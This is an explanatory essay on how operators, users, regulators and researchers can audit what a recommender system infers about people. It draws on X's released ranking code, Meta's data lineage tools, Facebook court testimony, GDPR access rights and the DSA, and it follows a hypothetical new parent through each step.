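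Twitter's 2023 code contained rules that people could read. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes a rule that could double a paying subscriber's score among people who did not follow them and quadruple it among those who did. If a learned model came to favour the same subscribers, no line of code would show it. The preference would be in the authors' embeddings and the neural network, and an engineer would have to compare the scores of otherwise similar paying and non-paying authors to find it.

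Some of the older embeddings were also easier to interpret. The earlier system that X published includes SimClusters, which detects communities of users and uses them as the coordinates of its embeddings. An engineer could look up which accounts belonged to a community. But the system as a whole was hardly transparent. *X just open sourced its algorithm*, a newsletter's guide to the May 2026 code, describes the 2023 version as a sprawl of services with hundreds of hand-built features. A neural network combined many of these features, and an engineer who knew a feature's name still would not know how the network used it.

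Zhai and colleagues at Meta tested whether a model could do without such features. They measured prediction error by normalised entropy, which compares a model's loss with the loss from always predicting the average rate. Lower is better, and they considered a difference of 0.001 significant. On the main engagement task, the old model scored 0.4982 with its full set of features and 0.5053 with only the new model's inputs. The new model scored 0.4845. The researchers concluded that it could recover from the sequence what the hand-built features had supplied. The result fits that explanation, but the new model may predict Maya's clicks without containing a number that corresponds to, say, her click rate on parenting videos.

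Zhai and colleagues also argue that relying on fewer features can make recommenders much more "privacy friendly". An operator that stores fewer named facts about people has less to leak or misuse. But the model may recover the same information from behaviour, as with deleted tags, and then the operator loses only the label that would have let its staff see what the model was using.

Along with anonymous behaviour, Meta's learned sequence still includes users' languages, the cities they connect from, the communities they have joined and demographic facts. A version that received only the items people had interacted with was much worse at predicting what they would consume, with an error of 0.7903 compared with 0.7645 for the full version.

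X's code still contains heuristics, which is consistent with X's wording. They include the twelve filters X lists and hand-written score adjustments for repeated authors and unfollowed accounts. Aras's *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* describes the released system as much more than a program that scores and sorts posts, since it also judges posts and inserts items after ranking. An engineer can say exactly why a post with a muted word disappeared. The code also includes classifiers that assign posts to categories, which could help staff describe a user's history in words. But none of these components would explain why the transformer gave a video about life insurance a high score for Maya.

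### Are such models impossible to interpret?

Chris Meserole's *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?*, published by Brookings, calls large recommenders "effectively impossible to comprehend and interpret." It puts Facebook's news feed model at 12 trillion parameters, and Meserole argues that no one can reliably identify why a system of that size made a particular recommendation. He advises policymakers to ask for access to a model's outputs instead of its code and parameters.

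An operator can test why its model made a recommendation, even though Meserole is right that nobody can understand such a model by reading its parameters one at a time. The operator has the parameters, the user's history and the means to run the model again. It could remove the newborn videos from Maya's history and recalculate the score for the life insurance video. If the score fell from 0.30 to 0.05, the newborn videos would explain most of it. The operator can run thousands of these tests without understanding the individual parameters. On X, candidate isolation makes the tests easier because the other posts in the batch cannot affect the result.

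Operators also routinely experiment on live users. On Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, *GEMs* (2026) compared two groups, each with 5% of users, for a week. One group got recommendations from a model that used only each user's latest 256 interactions, and the other got them from a new model designed for longer histories. The new model did better on all the main measures, but the company couldn't tell from this which facts about people's lives the older interactions had revealed.

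Most of these tests measure sales or engagement, and they are too imprecise to be good tools for studying a trait. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a 15-day test on 1688, a Chinese wholesale site, in which a new model raised the value of sales by 3.4% over the previous generative model, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 6.1%. An effect limited to a small group, such as new parents, would be even harder to measure. An experiment can also establish an effect without explaining it. Twitter's own researchers found that its feed amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in most of the countries they studied, but could not say why.

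Studying only outputs, as Meserole recommends, would miss any trait that the model encodes but doesn't use. Finding such traits requires access to the embeddings and a group of users whose traits the operator already knows. For sexual orientation or religion, collecting that information may require an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR, which can stop an operator even if it has enough computing power.

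For a trait that someone has named in advance, then, the model's opacity mostly makes the audit more expensive. The operator has to save snapshots and histories, find suitable users and pay people to run the tests. If the model took up 5 terabytes, a year of daily snapshots would need about 1.8 petabytes, which a large platform could afford. But if Maya asked for everything the model had inferred about her, the operator could not produce a complete answer this way, because someone has to think of each trait before testing for it.

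## What internal logs and data lineage can show

Even a test for one named trait needs records. To find out why Maya, the new parent, saw a life insurance video last Tuesday, the operator has to know what data and which model the system used that day. A serving log, which records what happened each time the system built a feed, can contain this information if the operator kept one. Data lineage traces a piece of data from where the company collected it to the systems that received it.

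### A complete record of one recommendation

To replay a decision, the operator runs the same model on the same inputs and checks that the resulting feed is the same. A complete log of one of Maya's requests would have eight parts, but replay doesn't need all of them.

| Part | What it holds | Role in replay |
|---|---|---|
| Request | User identifier, time, language, device | Needed |
| Candidates | The posts that retrieval found | Needed, unless the operator can rerun retrieval on the same posts |
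| Input values | Event history, context, facts about each post | Needed |
| User embedding | The numbers that represented Maya at that moment | The model can recompute it |
| Model version | The exact parameters, code and action weights | Needed |
| Scores | Predicted probabilities and weighted sums | Replay recomputes them, and a stored copy shows whether it worked |
| Final order | What Maya saw after filtering and advertisements | Same as for scores, if the operator kept the filtering rules |
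| Response | What she watched, liked or skipped | Not needed, but shows whether the predictions were right |

If the ranking includes random variation, the log must also record the random numbers used. X reuses recent scores, so its log would need to record when each score was computed as well as when the request was made.

The model version is the part most easily lost, because a log can name a version whose parameters nobody kept. The two-number example from the previous section shows why the current model can't replace the old one. Suppose the log holds a user embedding of (0.8, 0.6), but the operator has kept only a retrained model, in which every embedding is rotated by 37 degrees. The cycling post is now at (0, 1) and the cookery post at (1, 0). Combining the old user embedding with the new post embeddings gives 0.6 for cycling and 0.8 for cookery, so cookery comes first. The original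 scores were 0.96 for cycling and 0.28 for cookery, so cycling came first. The operator could avoid the mismatch by recomputing the user's embedding with the new model, but then it would learn what the new model recommends, and that model may have learned different patterns.

### What a full log would cost

Suppose a service has one billion users who each make 100 requests a day, and the ranking model scores 500 candidates per request. That makes

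1,000,000,000 × 100 × 500 = 50 trillion scores a day

At 100 bytes per score, the log grows by 5 petabytes a day, or about 1.8 exabytes (1,800 petabytes) a year. A hundred bytes is enough for two eight-byte identifiers, one for the request and one for the post, and fifteen four-byte predictions. Sixty predictions, as in X's August code, would increase each entry to 256 bytes and the log's growth to 12.8 petabytes a day.

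User embeddings add little storage, since each request needs only one. At 512 four-byte numbers each, they come to about 0.2 petabytes a day. Copying an 8,192-event history into every log entry would add more than 6 petabytes a day, but the operator can instead keep one dated list of events per user and record in each entry the latest event on the list at that time. Daily model snapshots also take little storage. Saving a 5-terabyte model every five minutes, to keep up with a system like ByteDance's, would take 1.4 petabytes a day, or less if the operator saved only the rows that had changed.

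A very large company could store all this. Meta (2025) says an "exabyte" data warehouse supports its AI training and analytics. But the log would be hugely expensive and people would hardly ever read it, so companies usually keep a sample.

Keeping one request in 1,000 cuts the 5 petabytes to 5 terabytes a day. The sample still holds 100 million requests, which is plenty for estimating how often the service recommends videos about newborns. It is much less useful for questions about Maya, who makes 100 requests a day and so appears in it about once every ten days. There is a 25% chance that it holds nothing from her first two weeks as a parent. The operator could instead keep every request from one user in 1,000. It would then have complete histories for a million people and none for anyone else, and only about ten of those people would have a trait shared by one person in 100,000.

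Another way to save space is to log only the posts that people saw. If a feed shows 35 of 500 candidates, this saves 93% of the space, but nobody can later use the log to find out why the concert videos disappeared from Maya's feed. Training can create a log of roughly this kind anyway. Facebook (2022) gave a US court a table of data systems, including one that joins features, impressions and clicks as they happen to prepare training data for ranking advertisements. Training doesn't require a record of which version of the model chose each advertisement, so a log made for it may be no use for replay.

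### The Facebook memo and the court hearing

Facebook's table came from a lawsuit over how the company had handled users' data. Its engineers had already warned that they could not trace data through its systems.

In 2021, privacy engineers on Facebook's advertising team told the company's leadership in a memo that they lacked adequate control over how their systems used data, and so couldn't confidently promise that "we will not use X data for Y purpose". They compared user data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake. Vice's technology site, Motherboard, published the memo in April 2022. Facebook replied that the memo left out its extensive processes and controls and did not prove that the company was breaking privacy law. The company also told Motherboard that it did not yet have technical control over every piece of data.

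An operator needs both serving logs and records of training data. *Leak Reveals Facebook Data Management At Odds with GDPR* (Carroll, 2022) quotes the engineers as writing in the memo that certain data from users who had opted out "is used in training but not in ranking or targeting". A serving log would correctly show that the ranking model did not receive this data when it ranked advertisements, but only a record of the training data would show that the model had learned from it.

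The lawsuit followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. The plaintiffs asked for everything Facebook held about them. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Amended Order Regarding Production of Named Plaintiff Data* (2022), Facebook produced more than a million pages, mostly from the tool that lets any user download their information. In October 2020 a judge ruled that the plaintiffs were also entitled to data that Facebook had inferred from their activity. The court's special master, technical expert Daniel Garrie, then tried to establish which systems held such data.

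Garrie questioned two engineers, Eugene Zarashaw and Steven Elia, about 55 of Facebook's systems. The Intercept (2022) reported their testimony in September, after the court unsealed it. When asked what the systems held, Zarashaw said, "I don't believe there's a single person that exists who could answer that question." He added that answering it would take a significant team effort. When Garrie asked how to find out which systems contained data created by machine inference, Zarashaw said he didn't know. The Intercept dates the hearing to March 2022, but *Meta's internal use of data and the DMA* (2022), by the campaign group ICCL, cites the transcript and dates it to 17 February.

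ICCL, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, called this "data anarchy". Meta, Facebook's parent company, answered in a statement printed in Vice's *Facebook Engineers Admit They Don't Know What They Do With Your Data* that no single engineer could be expected to know where every piece of user information was. That is a fair answer to the testimony, since a team may be able to answer a question that one engineer can't. It is less convincing as an answer to Facebook's January 2022 court filing, in which the company said it had not previously compiled descriptions of what its data systems were for or a full list of the units that used them. ICCL counted that explanation 149 times, once for each system.

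In July 2022, Garrie ordered Facebook to search a sample of 500 of the 11,051 tables that it had identified in Hive, its data warehouse, as possibly containing the plaintiffs' data. Each side was to choose half of the sample. He also ordered Facebook to produce five types of data from Hive, including ad interests, which are recorded labels. None of the five types was an embedding, although the sampled tables might have contained embeddings.

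Garrie asked where the data was. Even with a perfect answer, the plaintiffs would have learned only which tables and models to examine for inferences about them.

### What Meta's lineage tracking records

Meta has since described Privacy Aware Infrastructure, a large effort to trace its data. According to Meta (2024), its older controls relied on checks written into individual programs, which became unmanageable when a rule had to cover dozens of systems. Its newer tool, Policy Zones, labels data and checks the rules for that label whenever a program tries to move the data. Integrating Policy Zones took years, and a single complex rule could involve hundreds or thousands of engineers.

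To place these controls, Meta has to know where data goes. Meta (2025) illustrates this with religion in Facebook Dating. A user enters their religious views, which the app may use to suggest matches but which Meta says it will not use to personalise its other products. One set of tools analyses the program code to work out where the value could go. Another, Privacy Probes, samples real requests and compares their inputs with their outputs. If "Atheist" enters and also appears in a log, the tool records a flow with high confidence. If a list of two religions enters and the number 2 comes out, the tool finds no match and gives the flow low confidence, so that a person can review it.

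This kind of matching would fail on an embedding, because none of its numbers resemble anything the user entered. For AI systems, Meta also reads the settings of each training job, which list the data and features used. In the example, these settings connect a feature called DATING_USER_RELIGION_SCORE to a model called dating_ranking_model. The resulting map has billions of connections, according to *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis* (Jha and Aydin, 2026).

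The map shows that a religion score reached the dating model. It doesn't show how much weight the model gives the score, or whether the model uses it to suggest people of the same faith or for something its engineers never considered. The map could also show that no religion field reached the model behind the main Facebook feed. That would be good evidence that Meta had kept its promise about the field, but the feed model might still encode religion from the pages people like. The map would show those likes flowing into the model, but nobody would have labelled them as religious data.

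Later versions add detail but do not close this gap. Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) describes records that link warehouse tables to training jobs and to the model snapshots those jobs produce. For calls to language models, the system also records the snapshot used, its input and its output, which is close to what replay requires. The post describes this for products such as Meta's AI glasses but does not mention doing the same for feed ranking.

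Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) describes how the company determines what each piece of data means. A column called "age" might hold a person's age, or how long a temporary file should last. Written rules now classify about 85% of cases and a language model handles the rest, using evidence such as source code, ownership and lineage. Meta records the versions of the rules, prompt and evidence behind each decision so that it can reproduce the decision later. The system also covers embeddings. This evidence could show that a column of embeddings came from people's viewing histories, but not that the embeddings separate new parents from everyone else.

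### Why a full log would not name the inferences

Suppose an operator had perfect data lineage and logged everything, including the values inside the network. The model processes information about Maya only as numbers, so the log must contain whatever the model has inferred about her. It might therefore seem that the operator would know what the model had inferred.

The last step fails because the log records numbers without their meanings. An entry might record that user 48213 had an embedding beginning 0.12, −0.87 and a 0.31 chance of finishing post 991. An engineer could confirm every digit without learning that user 48213 has a baby. Connecting the numbers with parenthood would require a probe, and the log doesn't contain the user disclosures needed to train one.

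Testing what a recommender inferred in the past requires saved records. An operator can train a probe on today's embeddings without any log, but the results apply only to today's model. To learn what the model encoded about people in March, the operator needs embeddings from March. To recalculate a past score after removing some videos from Maya's history, it needs both the original history and the model from that day. An auditor who develops a better test next year can run it on a past snapshot only if the operator has kept that snapshot.

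Logs are even more useful if the operator plans for tests when it builds the feed. Stray, in *Show me the algorithm*, describes adding a little randomness to the order of posts so that the log can later help evaluate rankings the service never used. Suppose chance puts a concert video first in 10% of feeds like Maya's. An analyst can give each recorded response to those videos ten times the weight to estimate what would have happened if concerts had always come first. The log has to include the 10% probability because the analyst needs it to choose the right weight. Stray cautions that the method misses effects that build up over time, such as posts going viral or people changing their behaviour.

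### Keeping logs and deleting data

A full serving log would be one of the most revealing files an operator held. Anyone who read Maya's log could guess without a probe that she had a baby.

Article 5 of the GDPR gives operators reasons both to keep such a log and to delete it. As ICCL summarises the article, a company must collect no more personal data than its purposes require, delete the data once it no longer needs them, and be able to prove that it complies. Logs could supply some of that proof. But a possible future audit is a poor justification for keeping a billion people's viewing histories, and the GDPR sets no specific retention period. Lawsuits can also lead operators to keep data. Facebook told the California court that it had preserved some Hive tables because of that case and related ones.

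If Maya asks the operator to erase her data, it may have to remove her from the logs and from every saved snapshot that contains her embedding, and would then be unable to replay her feeds. Lineage helps the operator find this data, and Carroll points out that a company must be able to trace personal data to honour requests for access or erasure.

An operator could reduce the conflict by keeping different records for different periods. Model code, action weights and release dates contain little information about any individual, so it could keep them for years. It might keep full logs for 30 days, and after that only a sample with the account names removed. At 5 petabytes a day, the full logs would take up 150 petabytes at any time. The sample still wouldn't be anonymous, because a long viewing history can identify someone by itself. And if a journalist discovers in June that new parents got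 strange recommendations in March, the operator can no longer reconstruct what most of them saw.

For longer studies, the operator could ask volunteers for permission to keep their full records and to disclose the traits needed for a probe. With 100,000 volunteers, the log would grow by only 500 gigabytes a day. But the volunteers would probably include few people who hide their sexual orientation or religion, which is much the same gap as in Kosinski and colleagues' study.

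## What users, researchers and the public can obtain

An operator's staff can test whatever logs and model snapshots the company has kept. Everyone else can examine only what the operator provides. In the EU, users can request their own data under the GDPR, and researchers can apply for data under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Anyone can download the code that X has published.

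### What Maya can request

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company processes about them. For certain automated decisions, it also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Large platforms usually let users download much of their data from a settings page, without a formal request.

Maya's download might contain her viewing history, her likes and a list of interests used for advertising. If the list includes "new parent", she knows that the operator recorded that label and whether it is right. If the label is missing, she can't tell whether the operator doesn't store it or left it out of the file. In the Facebook lawsuit, the judge ruled that the plaintiffs were entitled to more than the download tool had given them.

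The accuracy of such a list is easier to check than its completeness. If it contains 40 interests and Maya recognises 30 as hers, she would judge it 75% accurate. To measure its completeness, she would need to know how many labels the operator stores. If the operator stores 60, the list contains two-thirds of them. Encoded attributes have no such total, because a tester can always think of another trait to look for.

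*A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022) argues that platforms should tell users which interests and attributes they may have inferred, which actions led to each inference, and how they obtained any data from elsewhere. An operator with good data lineage could do this for recorded labels. For an encoded attribute, it would first have to run a probe, which would create a new record. To tell Maya that her embedding suggests she has a baby, the operator would have to calculate a parenthood score that it may never have had before. A score for sexual orientation or religion would itself be sensitive data.

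### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what counts as meaningful information about the logic involved in an automated decision. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet explained only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it sent her a score indicating very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

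An Austrian court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also included a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check what the company disclosed.

The CJEU held that CK could demand an explanation, in terms a layperson could understand, of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used. A company cannot avoid explaining a calculation just because it is complex. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far the result would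 have changed if her data had been different.

An operator could give Maya that kind of explanation by rescoring the life insurance video without the newborn videos in her history and telling her how much those videos had raised the score. She would then know which behaviour mattered, but not whether the model had represented her as a parent. The operator might not know either, since this test doesn't require a probe. CK's case concerned a score based on factors such as age and address, so the CJEU did not have to decide whether "principles" include a trait that a model has learned without anyone naming it.

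Maya might not be entitled to the explanation. The duty applies "at least" to decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Ranking a feed fits the GDPR's definition of profiling, which includes predicting someone's preferences and interests. But moving a concert video down Maya's feed is much less serious than refusing CK a phone contract. She would have a better case if the system had decided whether she saw job or loan advertisements.

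The ruling also limits what a company can withhold as a trade secret. Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling CK more, and Austrian law generally denied access if it would compromise such a secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. The company must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if the information includes other people's data. In a dispute over a feed, a judge could therefore examine a comparison of Maya's scores with those of other users, even if Maya could not.

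### Whether an operator must hand over a user embedding

The judgment supports treating a user embedding as personal data, although the case concerned a credit profile. According to the CJEU, CK's right of access covered the profile that Dun & Bradstreet had created. Like a credit score, a user embedding is something a company calculates about a person, but it consists of several hundred numbers instead of one. The operator stores Maya's embedding with her account and uses it to predict what she will do. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, so an embedding can qualify even if its numbers, unlike a credit score, mean nothing to a human reader.

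Maya's case for getting a copy is weaker under some designs. If other users share her rows in an embedding table, the rows are not data about her alone. If the user tower calculates an embedding for one request and discards it, the operator may have nothing left to copy when she asks. The operator might also claim that disclosing the numbers would reveal a trade secret, and a regulator or court would have to assess that claim.

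If the operator sent Maya her 512 numbers, she could do almost nothing with them alone, since they have no fixed meaning. If she also had the embeddings of some videos, she could calculate dot products and see which videos the system would retrieve for her. If she had the ranking model and her history, she could calculate her predicted actions. To probe the embedding for parenthood, she would need other people's embeddings and their disclosures about whether they are parents.

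Users could supply these themselves by pooling their files. If 10,000 people sent a university their embeddings and said whether they had recently become parents, and 2% had, the researchers would have data from 200 new parents for training and testing a probe. The embeddings would all have to come from the same snapshot of the model. But an operator normally has a month to answer a GDPR request, and if it retrained its model from scratch during that month, half the files might be incompatible with the rest.

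The GDPR also requires companies to present such information in an intelligible form, and the CJEU confirmed in CK's case that this applies to everything a person can request under Article 15. A bare list of 512 numbers would be hard to defend as intelligible. The operator could also explain how the system uses the embedding and give examples of videos that match it. Maya would understand that better than the numbers, but she would still have to guess what the matches had in common.

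### Data for researchers

Under Article 40(4) of the DSA, researchers can obtain data about many users, including non-public data, from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They apply to a national regulator, which vets them and then asks the platform for the data. Their work must help to identify or understand systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to fundamental rights, or assess how well the platform is reducing those risks. A study of whether recommenders encode sexual orientation or religion could qualify, but a question about Maya alone would not.

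The European Commission's detailed rules for this route, known as a delegated act, took effect on 29 October 2025. They list examples of data that researchers can request, including individual users' viewing and engagement histories, data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of experiments on new features. A user embedding arguably falls under the second example. Researchers could recruit volunteers willing to disclose a trait, then ask the platform for all their embeddings from the same snapshot. If the volunteers applied one by one, they might receive incompatible files.

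A request for every trait the model has inferred would probably fail. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request if it does not have the data, and a list of encoded traits does not exist until someone runs the probes. The platform can also object that access would endanger its security or trade secrets, but it must then propose another way to meet the researchers' needs. Researchers would therefore do better to ask for the embeddings and run the probes themselves.

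Another part of Article 40 covers data that is already public, such as posts and their share counts. In December 2025 the Commission fined X under the DSA, partly for failing to give researchers access to such data. Public data can show what people post, but not what X's feed showed a particular user or how the model represented that user.

The data a platform agrees to share can also be incomplete. Stray and colleagues describe a large set of web links that Facebook released with academic partners after delays. It lacked data from roughly half of Facebook's US users. If the missing users had different politics from the rest, researchers could reach the wrong conclusion about what the feed showed to each political group. Companies have also used such gaps to dismiss outside findings, even though outsiders cannot fill them.

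Stray and colleagues add that many of the most pressing questions are causal and cannot be answered with data alone, and they suggest that platforms could let outside researchers design and run experiments. Whether a model uses a trait it encodes is also a causal question of this kind.

### What X has published

Twitter released the first version of its code in March 2023. Fortune (2023) noted that the code left important machine-learning models undefined, and quoted a critic who called the release a political declaration. New York University's CSMaP considered the code heavily redacted and incomplete, but found no sign that the published parts were inauthentic. Social Media Today reported that the company never updated this version despite Musk's promises, but it had changed the action weights at least once.

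The January 2026 release covered the new system, but heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* pointed out that it lacked the action weights, so readers could see that a block counted against a post but not how much. Its README, *Phoenix*, described the machine-learning code as an example. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, considered the release less transparent than it might seem. He explained in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that earlier code had directly revealed a preference for Musk's posts, whereas the new system relies on a transformer to choose what people see.

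| Release | What X published | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Code for the older system, with readable rules and action weights | Details of important machine-learning models |
| January 2026 | The design of the new system and example code for Phoenix | Action weights, trained parameters, training data |
| May 2026 | A small trained version of Phoenix, code to run it, content classifiers, code for placing advertisements | Action weights, the full-size model |
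| August 2026 | Action weights, production code for training and running Phoenix, filters that limit a post's visibility | Apparently the full-size model's trained parameters, and the Grok-based tools that predict rule-breaking |

In May, X distributed the small model as an archive of about 3 gigabytes, so outsiders could run retrieval and ranking without training anything. X gives two sizes for this model, and at the larger one, a table of a million embeddings would take up about 1 gigabyte. The archive could therefore hold three such tables, one each for users, posts and authors. If it includes embeddings of real users, Maya could hash her identifier and find her two rows. But she would share those rows with other people, and they would come from the small model as it stood in May, so she could learn little from them about the production model.

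The August release is much larger. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said that people could run the ranker outside the company. To run the ranker that X itself uses, they would need the trained parameters that produce its predicted probabilities. Engineers call these parameters "weights", but they also use that word for the numbers that multiply the probabilities. X has published the multipliers. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August code, reports that the trained parameters for the live version of Phoenix are absent, along with the indexes used to find posts. Antipov describes synthetic data and scaled-down configurations that X supplied for experiments, which is consistent with the guide.

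The same guide lists other missing parts, including the auction that selects advertisements and the code that builds a user's action history. Maya might download everything she has ever liked and still not know how to arrange it in the form Phoenix requires. In several places, X has also replaced the threshold for applying a safety rule with 9.99.

### Why the code says nothing about Maya

The published code is the same for every user, so it cannot contain anything the model has inferred about one of them. A miniature recommender shows what is missing. Its code takes the embedding of the last video a person watched as their user embedding, u, and calculates the probability that they will finish a new video with embedding v as

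p = 1 / (1 + e^(−u · v))

The formula turns a large positive dot product into a probability near 1, and a large negative one into a probability near 0. Suppose the new video is about life insurance, and training could have produced either of two sets of parameters.

| Trained parameters | Last video watched | User embedding | Life insurance video | Dot product | Probability of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
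| Set A | Settling a newborn | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Set B | Settling a newborn | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Set A | A concert | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | −2 | 0.12 |

The code is identical in all three rows. The first row predicts that Maya will finish the video. The second changes only the parameters and the third changes only her history, and in both the prediction becomes that she will skip it. Someone with only the code cannot tell which row applies to Maya, and even with her history they cannot distinguish the first row from the second.

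Even with all three, they would have only a prediction, which would not show whether the model encodes parenthood.

### What the outside researchers tested

X gave some outside researchers early access to the August code. X says they trained and ran Phoenix independently, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). Pensler notes in *Auf GitHub* ("On GitHub") that the researchers were not named, so other people can't easily ask them what data they used or how well the model performed.

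If the account is right, the test showed that the code is complete enough to work outside X. That is useful, because a release can easily omit something the code needs to run. But the researchers trained the model on their own data, so its parameters could not show what X's model had learned about X's users.

It also could not show that X's servers run the code that X has published. In July Musk had promised to release the company's entire codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that it matched the live system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) ("Musk: X goes fully open source, with its post recommendation algorithm completely public"). Reviewers could check Phoenix by replaying a real request with the public code. They would need the production parameters, the user's history and X's log, none of which the public can download.

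### The Under the Hood page

Along with the August code, X began testing a settings page called Under the Hood. It shows whether X has applied labels to a person's account or posts in the past month that could limit how many people see them. Kumari reports that users must have posted at least ten times in the previous month to be eligible. The pilot is open only to a random selection of eligible accounts that are at least a year old.

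Users can download the results as a file of summary statistics. If someone published 40 posts and the file shows that three received a spam label, they would know that X had restricted some of their posts, but they might not be able to tell which ones.

These are recorded labels about what people publish. Antipov lists categories such as spam, malicious links, violent images, hate speech and impersonation. The page therefore helps authors who suspect that X is hiding their posts. It wouldn't show Maya what X has inferred about her from what she watches, and she wouldn't qualify for it anyway because she rarely posts.

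According to Social Media Today, Coleman has suggested that users give a language model the source code and their account data, then ask what affects their posts' visibility. That could work for labels, because the code shows which ones restrict a post. If Maya asked the model why she kept seeing life insurance videos, it could describe the ranking formula correctly and suggest a plausible reason, but it could not calculate her scores.

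### What the code does reveal

The published code still lets outsiders see things they could previously only guess at. The action weights show what X has set the system to optimize. A predicted 1% chance that someone will copy a post's link adds as much to the post's score as a predicted 40% chance that they will like it. Critics can debate whether that is a good objective without knowing anything about a particular user.

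The filters can explain why an author keeps getting replies from regular readers but stops attracting new ones. According to Antipov, posts with certain spam labels remain visible to the author's followers but are not recommended to strangers. In the code, negative reactions also count in ranking only if the person saw the post in their home feed. If people share a link to a post in a group chat and all report it from there, their reports should not have the same effect on recommendations as reports from the home feed.

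Code can also rule out explanations. Someone who suspects that X promotes posts from small accounts can find the rule in the code. In August it applied to posts less than a day old, with a threshold of 1,000 views and a limit of 1,000 followers, though some settings varied between experimental groups. If the code has no such rule for another suspected preference, that preference may come from the trained model or from a part that X has withheld, or it may not exist. An outsider would have to test the system's behaviour to find out.

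How much a rule matters is harder to work out. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but the Knight First Amendment Institute warned against concluding that those posts reached two to four times as many people. A higher score changes who sees a post, their responses change later predictions, and the final effect depends on the user and the post. Only Twitter could know the size of this effect, and only if it had run an experiment. Stray and colleagues similarly point out that a high weight for one type of post won't fill anyone's feed with it if few people are producing it.

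X says it withheld the Grok-based tools so that spammers could not use them to evade its rules. This is a reasonable concern, and Stray and colleagues also mention the risk that open code will help people manipulate a recommender. The case for keeping the production embeddings secret is stronger, because outsiders could probe them for religion and other sensitive traits. Controlled access to the embeddings under the DSA is safer than publishing them.

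Researchers can learn something about the design without studying X's users. In *How do recommender systems learn political opinions*, Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti used partly synthetic data to study step by step how a recommender comes to represent politics. They found that recommenders can inadvertently arrange users by ideology, even from minimal data of a kind that platforms commonly hold. With the August training code, others could try something similar on Phoenix. They could create artificial users, give some of them the viewing habits of new parents, train the model, and check whether those users end up with similar embeddings. If they do, that would show that Phoenix can learn to encode parenthood from such habits. It would not prove that X's own version has done so, because real new parents may behave less consistently than artificial ones.

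## Testing a recommender by changing its inputs

Training Phoenix on artificial users shows what it can learn. To find out how a live recommender responds to behaviour, a tester has to change an input and see whether the recommendations change. Outsiders can change only the inputs they control, such as the videos an account watches or the picture in an advertisement they paid for. The operator can also keep a random group of users off the personalised system, withhold one kind of data from the model, or delete a video from someone's history and recalculate the scores.

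### Accounts run by scripts

A sock-puppet account is one that a researcher or a script runs to see how the recommender responds to chosen behaviour. Suppose a researcher creates 200 accounts with the same age, language and location. At three in the morning, 100 of them, picked at random, watch videos about newborns, and the other 100 watch cookery videos. If the recommender then shows the first group far more videos about life insurance, the likely cause is what the accounts watched, because nothing else differs systematically between the groups.

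In 2021 the Wall Street Journal ran hundreds of accounts like these on TikTok, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022). Each bot spent longer on videos about certain subjects, and TikTok soon showed it many more of them. In less than half an hour, TikTok was showing large numbers of depressing videos to one bot that lingered on videos about sadness and depression. That December, Finnish researchers repeated the experiment and did not find this "rabbit hole" effect.

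The two results don't necessarily conflict. A recommender's output depends on an account's history and on other users' reactions, so nobody can run exactly the same test twice. TikTok may also have changed its system between the experiments. Internal documents obtained by Der Spiegel showed that TikTok withheld some videos that its system predicted users would find interesting. A bot's feed could therefore contain few sad videos even if the model had correctly predicted that the bot would watch them.

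Bots also behave more consistently than people. A script can watch every sad video and skip everything else. Maya, the new parent, watches baby videos at night, but she may also watch the news, fall asleep halfway through a clip, or hand the phone to her partner. A bot test can show that the system reacts to a very clear pattern, but its reaction to Maya's mixed behaviour could be much weaker. Researchers also usually run bots in a web browser, which is far easier to automate than a phone app, but most people use the app, and the recommender may work differently there.

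Donated viewing histories solve the problem of unrealistic behaviour. Users download their data under the GDPR and give it to researchers. Clément Henin, a researcher on explaining algorithms, told AlgorithmWatch that he prefers this to asking people to install a browser plug-in, because only people enthusiastic about auditing would install one. But the people who donate their files may be unusual too. Because researchers haven't changed any inputs, donated histories only show correlations. If new parents in the sample saw more videos about life insurance, they may have searched for it themselves.

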